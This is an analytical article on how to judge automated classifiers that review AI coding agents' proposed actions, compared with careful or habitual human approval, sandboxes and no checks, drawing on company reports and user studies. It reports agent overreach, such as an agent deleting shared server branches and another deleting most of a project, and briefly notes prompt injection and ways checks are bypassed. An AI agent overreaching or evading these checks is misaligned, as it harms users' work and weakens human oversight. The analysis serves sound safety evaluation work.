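# Judging automated checks on AI agents' actions against how people really approve them

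## What is an action classifier compared with?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can act on a computer as well as write text. An agent asked to repair a broken program takes many steps, such as opening files, editing them, running the program, reading the error and trying again. Each step is called an *action*. The model proposes an action, and the software around the model carries it out and passes the result back. The action can be checked before the software carries it out.

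The coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, do much of their work through shell commands, which are lines of text that make the operating system do something. For example, `ls` lists the files in a folder, and `rm -rf build` permanently deletes the folder "build" and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Commands normally run with the user's permissions, so an agent with shell access can delete, publish or send almost anything the user could.

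Most programmers keep their code in git, a tool that stores parallel lines of work as "branches". Some branches exist only on a programmer's own machine, and others are on a server the team shares. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

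That deletion was a *dangerous action*, meaning one that could do serious harm and that the user had not authorised. If the user had named those server branches and asked for their removal, the same command would have been acceptable. The deletion was also *overreach*, where an agent goes beyond what its user authorised, usually while trying to help. Anthropic lists other causes of dangerous actions. An agent may mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page. A model might also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice.

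### Four ways to handle a proposed action

The simplest check is a *permission prompt*, a dialog that asks the user to allow or deny one proposed action before it runs. When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command. The dialog can also offer a "don't ask again" option, which turns a single approval into a standing one (Anthropic, *Configure permissions*).

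A *sandbox* limits what the agent's commands can reach, whatever the agent proposes. In *Inside the Codex sandbox*, Bolin (2026) describes limits on files and network access that the user controls. Bolin explains that they are there because running commands on the user's computer is risky and is one of the things Codex does most often. By default, Codex can read files, edit inside a designated folder and run local commands, with the network off. Deleting a branch on a server needs the network, so the agent would have to ask permission first. However, Anthropic points out that someone has to configure each new capability, and that any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

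An *action classifier* is a second model that reviews actions an agent proposes and allows or blocks each one. Anthropic calls its version auto mode and OpenAI calls its version Auto-review. Both products let some routine actions run without review. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and usually looks for a safer route. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

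The last option is *no check*, where every action runs without review. Claude Code offers this through its `--dangerously-skip-permissions` setting, and Codex through its Full Access mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists a few exceptions in Claude Code, such as deleting critical system folders, which still bring up a prompt unless the user turns that off too. The agent's training also still shapes which actions it proposes.

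These arrangements can be combined. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the classifier "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox stays the same and a model replaces the person who ruled on requests to leave it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran within the sandbox and needed no decision. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The classifier approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked. The sandbox settings therefore determine how much work any reviewer, human or automated, has to do.

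### How to score a reviewer

A few rates describe how well a reviewer does, and people easily confuse them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reviewer rules on 1,000 actions, 20 of which are dangerous.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Acceptable actions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All actions | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The *catch rate* is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer blocks, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The *miss rate*, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that it allows, here 20%. The *false-block rate*, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks, here 49 of 980, or 5%. *Prevalence* is the share of reviewed actions that are dangerous, here 2%. If the reviewer is a person answering prompts, the *approval rate* is the share of prompts that the person approves, here 935 of 1,000,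 or 93.5%.

The approval rate is the easiest of these to collect, since the software can count clicks without anyone deciding which actions were dangerous, but on its own it is a poor measure of safety. A second reviewer who refused 65 prompts at random would have the same approval rate and would stop, on average, between one and two of the 20 dangerous actions.

Low prevalence also means that three quarters of the blocks in the table fall on acceptable actions, even though the reviewer wrongly blocks only one acceptable action in twenty. Prevalence in ordinary use is probably well below 2%, judging by the seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot. A person answering prompts all day therefore sees almost nothing but harmless requests, which can cause *alert fatigue*, a decline in attention after seeing many warnings, most of them unimportant.

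### "Depends on what you're comparing against"

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its classifier let through 17% of the dangerous actions in a small set of real cases of overreach. It said that whether this is good "depends on what you're comparing against". It called the classifier a substantial improvement for someone who runs Claude Code with the checks switched off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, because that person would be giving up their own judgement for a model that sometimes makes mistakes. Anthropic intended auto mode for the first kind of user, and for tasks where the extra safety of careful approval isn't worth the effort. It warned against replacing careful human review with the classifier on high-stakes infrastructure.

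In that answer, Anthropic compares the same classifier, with the same miss rate, against two *comparators*, or arrangements that would be in place without the classifier. One is no check, and the other is *careful review*, in which a person reads and understands each action before deciding.

It leaves out a third kind of user, who receives every prompt and approves nearly all of them with little or no reading. Anthropic knew about this *habitual approval*, also known as rubber-stamping. The same article opens with users who stop paying close attention to what they approve, and it puts the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts at 93%. But it includes no assessment of the 17% for these users. They nominally have human review, but how much it protects them has to be measured, and the approval rate can't settle that, as the example of the random refuser above shows.

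In the earlier example of the request to clean up old branches, a user who reviews carefully reads the delete command in the prompt, notices that it would delete branches on the server, including her colleagues', and denies it. Anthropic's classifier should block the command too, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. Switching to the classifier would then save her some reading but make her no safer. On other commands she would be less safe, because she knows what she meant by her request and the classifier has to infer it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger correctly but then treated loosely related words from the user as consent.

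A user who approves by habit sees the same dialog, perhaps for the fortieth time that afternoon, and clicks "approve". The branches are deleted from the server. Here the classifier would have prevented the deletion. Without it, the session's record shows that the user formally authorised the deletion, so anyone investigating later could mistake it for a human decision.

With no check, the command runs as soon as the agent proposes it, and the user or a colleague finds out afterwards. The classifier would have saved the branches in this case too. Habitual approval and no check have the same result for this command, but they can differ over many commands, since even an inattentive user occasionally refuses one. Only habitual approval interrupts the user. The two probably also differ in how safe people believe they are, since a user who has turned every check off at least knows that nobody is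 reviewing the commands.

Real users move between these categories, partly because of the approval prompts themselves. Trębacz and colleagues describe three things that happen when approval becomes tiresome. Some users switch to Full Access. Some write standing rules so broad that they let almost anything out of the sandbox; in OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority had allowed every command that begins with "python", which is enough to run nearly any program. Others keep approving commands whose consequences they do not fully understand, because they are tired or lack expertise. Lack of expertise complicates the idea of careful review, because a user can read every word of a command and still not know what it will do. A policy of prompting for everything therefore produces a mix of all three comparators, in proportions that vary between teams.

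A classifier can also be compared with a sandbox. A sandbox rule that blocks network access blocks it every time, whereas a classifier makes a judgement and can be wrong. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review gives up determinism for expressivity compared with traditional security systems, and speed for security compared with Full Access. Loosening a working sandbox because a classifier is now in place is a different trade from only replacing approval prompts, and possibly a bad one.

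### From an option to the default

When users had to switch the classifier on, they could decide for themselves what to compare it with, because each of them knew, or could know, what they were giving up. Within about six months, users no longer had to switch it on.

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan, and OpenAI followed with Auto-review in April. On 10 July, according to an update to Anthropic's launch post, auto mode became available to all Claude Code users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that from 14 August new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start with the classifier instead of prompts, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen otherwise. Enterprise customers, and those who use Claude through its API or a cloud provider, kept prompts as the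 default for a few more weeks. According to its release notes for 25 and 28 September, Anthropic then extended the new default to every plan and provider, for sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code where nobody had configured a mode. On 22 October the company added that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Users can still get approval prompts, but they now have to ask for them. Anthropic recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, and reserves the mode without checks for isolated machines.

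Anthropic changed what it compared the classifier with when it changed the default. In March it presented the classifier mainly as a safer substitute for no check. By August it was testing whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts", and it rested its case partly on an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The March verdict, "arguably a regression", had left out that average user. For a default setting, this seems the right comparison to make first, since a default mostly affects people who never open the settings. But the average includes some users who were reading their prompts, and for them the March verdict may well still hold. Anthropic made some allowance for this at the end of the August announcement, where it continued to recommend that users review Claude's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure,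 the live systems that a business runs on.

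## How does the choice of comparator change the verdict?

Anthropic's March and August verdicts on its classifier can both be true, because each measures it against a different comparator. Suppose an agent proposes *N* actions, a share *p* of them is dangerous, and the reviewer has catch rate *k*. The expected number of dangerous actions that run is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *k*).

Switching from a reviewer with catch rate *k*₀ to a classifier with catch rate *k*₁ therefore prevents

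*N* × *p* × (*k*₁ − *k*₀)

dangerous actions. The result is negative if the old reviewer was better. Against this gain stands the cost of false blocks. A classifier with false-block rate *f* wrongly blocks *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* acceptable actions, some of which the old reviewer might have refused too.

In this example, 20 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The catch rates below are illustrative, though the classifier's rate is close to the 83% Anthropic reported in March.

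| Arrangement | Catch rate | Dangerous actions that run | Effect of switching to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 95% | 1 | 2 more run |
| Habitual approval | 15% | 17 | 14 fewer run |
| No check | 0% | 20 | 17 fewer run |
| Classifier | 85% | 3 | |

With a false-block rate of 0.4%, the classifier blocks about 40 of every 10,000 acceptable actions. Anthropic says a false block leads to a single retry. For someone who used to approve actions by habit, switching to the classifier adds about three retries for each dangerous action it prevents, which is a small burden if the alternative is a deleted branch.

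Replacing a careful reviewer with an automated check mainly saves time. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed volunteers as they approved or denied an agent's actions. With the interface that led to the fewest unsafe approvals, the median decision took 33 seconds. At that pace, reviewing 10,000 prompts takes 92 hours, or 46 hours for each of the two extra dangerous actions that careful review stops. With a sandbox, the total falls to under seven hours if only 720 of the 10,000 actions need a decision, as in OpenAI's snapshot.

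Medical researchers have a standard way to put both kinds of error on one scale. *Decision curve analysis revisited* weighs the harm of treating a healthy person against the benefit of treating a sick one. The "net benefit" of a test is its true positives minus its false positives, with each false positive multiplied by the ratio of that harm to that benefit. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* requires a classifier to beat two defaults, treating everyone and treating no one. For an agent, these correspond to blocking every action and having no check.

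If a dangerous action does 1,000 times the damage of a false block, the classifier in the example scores about 17, no check scores 0 and blocking everything scores 10. Above a ratio of about 3,300, blocking everything, which amounts to not giving the agent the work, scores highest. The true threshold is probably higher, because work that never gets done is a greater loss than a retry. The comparator in dispute here is a person who is already reviewing the actions, and neither default represents that.

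### Real users are a mixture

A company that changes a default setting replaces many reviewers at once. If a share *q* of them is careful and the rest approve by habit, their average catch rate is 0.95*q* + 0.15(1 − *q*). This exceeds the classifier's 85% only if *q* is above 87.5%. If the rest run no check, *q* has to be above 89.5%.

The weights in this average are shares of dangerous actions, so using shares of users instead can be misleading. Suppose 90% of users are careful, but each habitual approver handles three times as many actions as a careful user because clicking is quicker than reading. Careful users then review only 75% of the actions. If dangerous actions are equally common in both groups, manual review catches 75% of them, which is less than the classifier catches.

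The mix of automatic and manual approval also changes as users gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users let everything run automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users gave the agent more freedom. A comparator based on new users will therefore be too strict for the same people a year later.

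A classifier can reduce average harm while increasing it for some users. Suppose careful and habitual users each account for 10 of the 20 dangerous actions. Under manual review, the careful group lets through an average of 0.5 dangerous actions and the habitual group 8.5, for a total of nine. The classifier lets through an average of 1.5 from each group, for a total of three. Overall harm falls by two thirds, but the careful group's harm triples.

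The careful group can avoid that loss by continuing to review. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, who uses auto mode for most work but checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If the careful half of the example checked every call by hand, two dangerous actions would run instead of three. But this depends on people knowing which group they belong to. If the habitual approvers also thought they were careful and opted out, the total would go back to nine.

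### Replacing a reviewer or adding one

According to *Targeted test evaluation*, a guide to designing studies of medical tests, a new test can replace the existing test, follow it as an add-on, or come before it as triage to decide which patients get the existing test. An action classifier can fill any of these roles, and its value depends greatly on which one it fills.

The table above assumes that the classifier replaces the person. If both instead review every action and either can block it, a dangerous action runs only when both miss it. If their misses are independent, the miss rates multiply. For the careful reviewer, 5% × 15% is 0.75%, so on average 0.15 of the 20 dangerous actions run, compared with one when she reviews alone and three when the classifier replaces her. For the habitual approver, the combined miss rate is 12.75%, so about 2.6 dangerous actions run, compared with three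 under the classifier alone. Keeping the prompts for that user therefore takes 10,000 clicks to stop roughly half of one dangerous action on average.

It is usually too generous to assume that the careful reviewer's misses and the classifier's are independent, because a harmful command that looks routine will tend to get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.3, the number of harmful commands that run rises from 0.15 to about 0.6. In the worst case, the classifier misses everything the careful reviewer misses, so adding it stops no more harmful commands.

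Anthropic's August experiment gives a rough estimate of how much its testers would add to the classifier, because both judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Both blocked 137 of them, the classifier alone blocked 800, the testers alone blocked six, and neither blocked the other 110. The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands but only six (5%) of the 116 that the classifier missed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Most of the testers were not reviewing carefully, so these figures are weak evidence of what a careful person would add.

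Evidence from another task suggests that a careful person could add more. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had people and image-recognition models label the same 4,800 images. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's judgements and a model's, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two models. A person paired with a model therefore often did better than two people or two models. Pairing worked less well when one partner was much weaker. For example, a person paired with AlexNet, an old and comparatively inaccurate model, did not always beat two people. If the pattern carries over from images to shell commands, a careful person is a better second check on a classifier than another classifier is, but an inattentive person is a poor one.

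People may also change how they review once a classifier is there. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much a person can gain from an alarm under ideal conditions. The gain was largest when the person and the alarm were about equally good at telling danger from safety, and small when one was much better. Someone who trusted a weak alarm too much could do worse than with no alarm, and someone who trusted a strong alarm too little could make the combined result worse than the alarm's alone. In the running example, the careful reviewer and the classifier would together still beat her former 95% as long as her own catch rate stayed above two thirds and her misses remained independent of the classifier's.

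In triage, the classifier goes first and the person sees only what it flags. A dangerous action is stopped only if both catch it, so the catch rates multiply. If the classifier catches 85% and a habitual approver catches 15%, together they catch about 13%, which is worse than either alone, unless seeing fewer prompts makes the person more attentive. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a similar arrangement. A model cleared eight of the 18 actions in a simulated day and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% among those who ruled on all 18 actions. Fewer prompts did not make people stricter in this short session.

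### Comparing reviewers at the same false-block rate

A reviewer who blocks everything has a catch rate of 100%. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They sent recorded Claude Code actions to a stronger model than the one Claude Code's classifier normally uses. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to one of 24, but the stronger model had refused every one of the 197 requests that reached the classifier's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 acceptable actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

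Signal detection theory separates what changed here from real improvement. In this model, each action gives the reviewer some impression of danger, and the reviewer blocks it if the impression is stronger than a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the catch rate and the false-block rate together. How well the reviewer can tell dangerous actions from acceptable ones is a separate quantity, *d′* ("d-prime"). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the usual formula:

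*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-block rate),

where *z* turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Someone who refuses at random has a *d′* of zero, however many actions they refuse. The same work points out that a test which scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion.

Anthropic's classifier has two published operating points. Its first stage, a quick filter, wrongly blocks 8.5% of acceptable actions and misses 6.6% of real overreach. The full pipeline, which rechecks whatever the filter flags, wrongly blocks 0.4% and misses 17%. These rates give a *d′* of about 2.9 for the filter and 3.6 for the full pipeline. The second stage therefore makes the classifier more lenient and also better at telling overreach from acceptable actions, although the miss rates come from only 52 cases.

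The better operating point depends on how much damage a dangerous action does compared with a false block. In the running example, using the filter alone would stop about two more dangerous actions and cause about 810 more false blocks. That is worth it only if one dangerous action does more damage than roughly 390 false blocks.

In Yan's experiment, participants who approved every action by hand blocked 59.6% of the overreach, against 53.9% in the group where a model cleared some actions first. But they also blocked more of the actions that their task required, 5.9% against 3.1%. This gives a *d′* of about 1.8 for the manual group and 2.0 for the other. The manual group's higher catch rate therefore seems to reflect a stricter threshold rather than better judgement, though the difference between the groups is small. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, more informative prompts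 did improve discrimination. Between the plainest prompt and the most informative one, the catch rate rose from 45% to 76% and false blocks from 8% to 14%, which raises *d′* from about 1.3 to 1.8.

The table at the start of this section lists a catch rate for the careful reviewer but no false-block rate. If she wrongly refuses 5% of acceptable actions, her *d′* is 3.3, compared with 3.7 for the classifier. A stricter version of the classifier, set to the same 5%, would catch about 98% of dangerous actions, more than she does. If she wrongly refuses only 0.4%, her *d′* is 4.3 and she is better than the classifier at any threshold. The lower rate may be more realistic for someone who knows exactly what she asked for, but a study has to measure it.

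The theory also casts some doubt on the idea that people who approve nearly everything are simply careless. Meyer and Kuchar give the best threshold as a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more typical of danger than of safety an action must look before blocking it pays:

(1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false block)/(cost of a miss).

With 20 dangerous actions in 10,000, there are 499 safe actions for every dangerous one. A user who thinks approving a dangerous action is 100 times as bad as refusing a safe one should therefore refuse an action only if its features are at least about five times (499/100) as common among dangerous actions as among safe ones. Some leniency is reasonable when danger is this rare, but users go wrong when they underestimate the harm of approving a dangerous action or don't look at the action at all.

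False blocks can also drive users away, which a count of retries doesn't measure. OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower catch rate for its code-review agent in exchange for fewer false alarms, arguing that people bypass a noisy defence. Anthropic's first-stage filter catches 93.4% of overreach, and its full pipeline catches 83%. If the filter's extra false blocks led more than 11% of users to turn off every check, using the filter alone would catch less overreach overall than the full pipeline.

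Counting dangerous actions also treats them as equally bad. Two of the seven cases of overreach in Yan's experiment were buying $12 of travel insurance and permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Suppose that, of the 20 dangerous actions in the running example, 18 do one unit of damage each and two do 50 each. A classifier that misses three of the small ones allows three units of damage, while a careful reviewer who misses one of the large ones allows 50. The formula at the start can handle this if one applies it separately to each level of severity, multiplies by the damage and adds up the results. That requires a catch rate for each level, and the severe cases have the least data.

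### When agents do more

All the comparisons so far keep *N* × *p*, the number of dangerous attempts, the same before and after the switch. In practice it will probably change, because people adopt classifiers partly so that their agents can do more. Swapping the reviewer doesn't change the agent's permissions, but a faster reviewer still affects how much the agent does.

The classifier in the example misses 15% of dangerous actions and the habitual approver misses 85%. Switching from the approver to the classifier therefore breaks even if the agent then makes about 5.7 times as many dangerous attempts. For example, 17 get through whether the approver reviews 20 attempts or the classifier reviews about 113. Beyond that point the switch causes more harm, even though the classifier is far better at judging any one action.

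The break-even point also depends on the comparator. It is 6.7 for users who had no check and 3 for an even mix of careful and habitual users, who together miss 45%. For careful reviewers it is one third, so dangerous attempts would have to fall by two thirds for the switch to do no harm.

How much more agents do is uncertain. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted for review). If dangerous attempts also rose by 25%, fewer than four would get through in the example, far below the habitual approver's 17. But finished code changes are an imperfect measure of what an agent attempts. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An agent that pauses less often does not necessarily do nine times the work, so this figure does not show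 that the increase exceeds the break-even point.

Individual cases come closer to a factor of 5.7. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions in parallel, and that one agent worked from ten in the evening until five in the morning. Someone who went from one supervised session to four, each running twice as long, would have eight times the exposure. The share of dangerous actions can also rise if people hand over more sensitive work once the prompts stop. Twice as many actions, with three times the share of dangerous ones, would be a sixfold increase in dangerous actions, enough to pass 5.7.

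Retries also add to the exposure, because if a blocked agent tried the same harmful action in a different form, the classifier would have another chance to miss it. With a 15% miss rate and independent rulings, at least one of three attempts would get through 39% of the time. Real rulings on similar commands are surely correlated, which lowers that figure, and Claude Code's limit of three blocks in a row caps consecutive tries.

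Road safety and public health researchers use the term risk compensation for a related effect, in which a protective measure leads people to take more risk. Their findings are mixed. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that compensation was at best partial. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews studies of cyclists, including one in which helmets had no effect on speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet on. These findings give little reason to expect extra risk-taking to cancel a large gain in catch rate. But the comparison with helmets is limited, because helmets aren't sold as a way to cycle faster, whereas longer unattended runs are one of the main reasons to use an action classifier.

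Whether extra exposure counts against the classifier also depends on whether harm is measured per task or in total. Suppose an agent does six times the work and dangerous attempts rise in proportion. Then 18 dangerous actions run instead of 17, but the harm per finished task falls by more than 80%. Harm per task may be the right measure for a company deciding whether the agent's work is worth its risks, while a team responsible for a single production database has more reason to look at the total.

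## What do users do with permission prompts in practice?

The habitual approver who stops 15% of dangerous actions and the careful reviewer who stops 95% are both hypothetical. Evidence about real users comes mostly from the companies whose agents they use, usually as an approval rate. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Refusals therefore fell from about one prompt in 14 to one in 33. Anthropic doesn't say which period or users either figure covers, so the drop could mean that users became less attentive or that the agents proposed fewer actions worth refusing.

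Users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approve at almost the same rate. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports on one week of interactive command-line sessions. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its actions, and users approved 97.1% of the requests. At these rates, a user would see 158 prompts in 1,000 actions and refuse four or five of them.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, a much higher rate than for commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. The difference does show that users are willing to refuse, but they would probably reject plans more often than commands even if they read everything. Rejecting a plan is often just a way of asking for a different approach, and once the user has agreed to a plan, the commands that carry it out contain less to object to.

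Other evidence also suggests that users object often, though seldom to single commands. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents. Users pushed back in about half of all turns (a turn is one user message and the agent's response to it). Mostly they corrected the agent or reported that something had failed, and in 4.5% of turns they interrupted it. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. These developers mainly supervise the direction of the work, whereas a permission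 prompt requires them to judge whether one command is safe to run.

### Switching the prompts off

Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts, or none. In Claude Code they can write an *allow-rule*, a line in a settings file that lets every matching command run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had blanket rules for "python" or similar programs, such as `Bash(python:*)`, which Anthropic treats as nearly equivalent to allowing any command. If both percentages are shares of all active users, as their sum suggests, almost everyone who writes a shell rule allows nearly any command. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

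OpenAI's own staff do the same. Trębacz and colleagues found blanket rules for "python" in internal traffic. One settings file there always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, a command that starts another Codex session with the checks off. The security company UpGuard collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from GitHub and found that developers had granted extensive rights to download from the web and to read, write and delete files without a prompt. UpGuard has a commercial interest in such risks, and developers who publish their local settings may be less cautious than most.

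Users may set broad rules partly because of the options the dialog offers. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built a dialog with standing permissions of limited scope, such as searching only within the current project's folder. They had 16 people use both this dialog and an ordinary one, in which "always allow" covers everything a tool can do. Participants granted the limited permissions 3.5 times as often as the unlimited ones in the ordinary dialog. The test was small and the researchers were evaluating their own system, but it suggests that people want to stop answering the same question and will accept a narrow permission that lets them do so if they can find one.

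Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines users who once gave standing approval to a harmless test command with users who never see a prompt. The share of sessions that start in bypass mode is clearer: 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions do. In Kiro, users started 13.4% of sessions with the equivalent setting, `trust-all-tools`.

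New users let everything run automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises to over 40% by a user's 750th session, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study that The Decoder reported on. Anthropic interprets the rise as a gradual build-up of trust, but adds that some users may just be changing a default that never suited them.

These figures are better evidence about the human baseline than the approval rate is, because people can't catch an action they are never asked about. If dangerous actions are as common in the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode as in the rest, even perfect review of every prompt would stop only 75% of all dangerous actions, less than the 83% that Anthropic's classifier caught in March. Broad allow-rules would lower that maximum further.

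However, the ceiling applies to all users, while a change of default affects only some of them. Users who have set bypass mode as their own default keep it, so the classifier replaces nothing in their sessions. Some people turn the prompts off only on isolated machines, where an agent can do little damage.

### What developers say about their own approvals

Surveys can reach the users who still answer prompts, but they depend on people knowing and admitting how carefully they read. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think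 is probably an underestimate.

In the interviews, one practitioner described worrying about permissions at first, then no longer caring after seeing the same kinds of request again and again. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A third approved requests without much thought when a deadline was close. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue or hurry. This is a problem for any system that decides what to allow based on past clicks.

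About three quarters of respondents also said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If these self-reports are accurate, a user could approve a hundred file reads without checking them and still stop to check a deletion, and their approval rate would be close to that of someone who never reads the prompts.

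In the earlier example, manual review beat the classifier only if careful users accounted for more than 87.5% of dangerous actions. The 47.7% who claim to read carefully fall well short of that, even if they all do. But the threshold depends on made-up catch rates, and people who skim may well stop more than the 15% assumed in the example for everyone else.

Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, and 64% of their respondents said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was lower for each type alone, ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. So for each type, most respondents did not report doing this often.

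Surprisingly, 61% of developers who carefully review the code that agents write often approved some type of action without close review, against 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. A team therefore can't infer from careful code review that its members also read their permission prompts. However, developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line record of what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action without a close look.

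Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, since developers who approve freely may run into more incidents and learn of them that way.

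In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, some describing actual losses and others only a weakness. They counted weak or absent user review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. For example, one user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

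In 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompt gave the user too little information. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever `setup.py` contains. The careful reviewer in the earlier examples would need to open the file as well as read the prompt, and presumably few people who say they read prompts carefully do that every time. People post such reports when something has gone wrong or when they have found a flaw, so the counts can't show how often approvals lead to harm.

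### Does review loosen with experience?

The best evidence on how reviewers change over time comes from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents. They divided 11,429 reviews from seven months of 2025 into ten equal groups, ordered by how much experience the reviewer had at the time. From the first group to the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The approval rates are far below those for permission prompts partly because a reviewer can comment on a pull request without approving or rejecting it.

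Comparing the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

Growing leniency toward all code can't explain the trend. Yu and colleagues gathered reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects and found that approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' code rose. But they could only compare monthly averages, because too few people had reviewed enough of both kinds of code to compare each reviewer's own approval rates.

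The rival explanation is that the agents improved. All four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the agents' code quality. If the agents' code got better while human-written code stayed the same, the study would show the same contrast between them. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. They argue that someone who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before. But better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, which weakens this argument.

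Yu and colleagues also tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the calendar date, and found that experience predicted approval better. This counts somewhat against the explanation that the agents improved, since their updates arrived on the same dates for every reviewer. But each reviewer's experience increases with the date, so the data can't separate the two well. The study is consistent with habituation but doesn't establish it. It also concerns a slower task than answering permission prompts, and its reviewers could read the whole change.

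Anthropic gives a more favourable account of experienced users, who let more actions run automatically but interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

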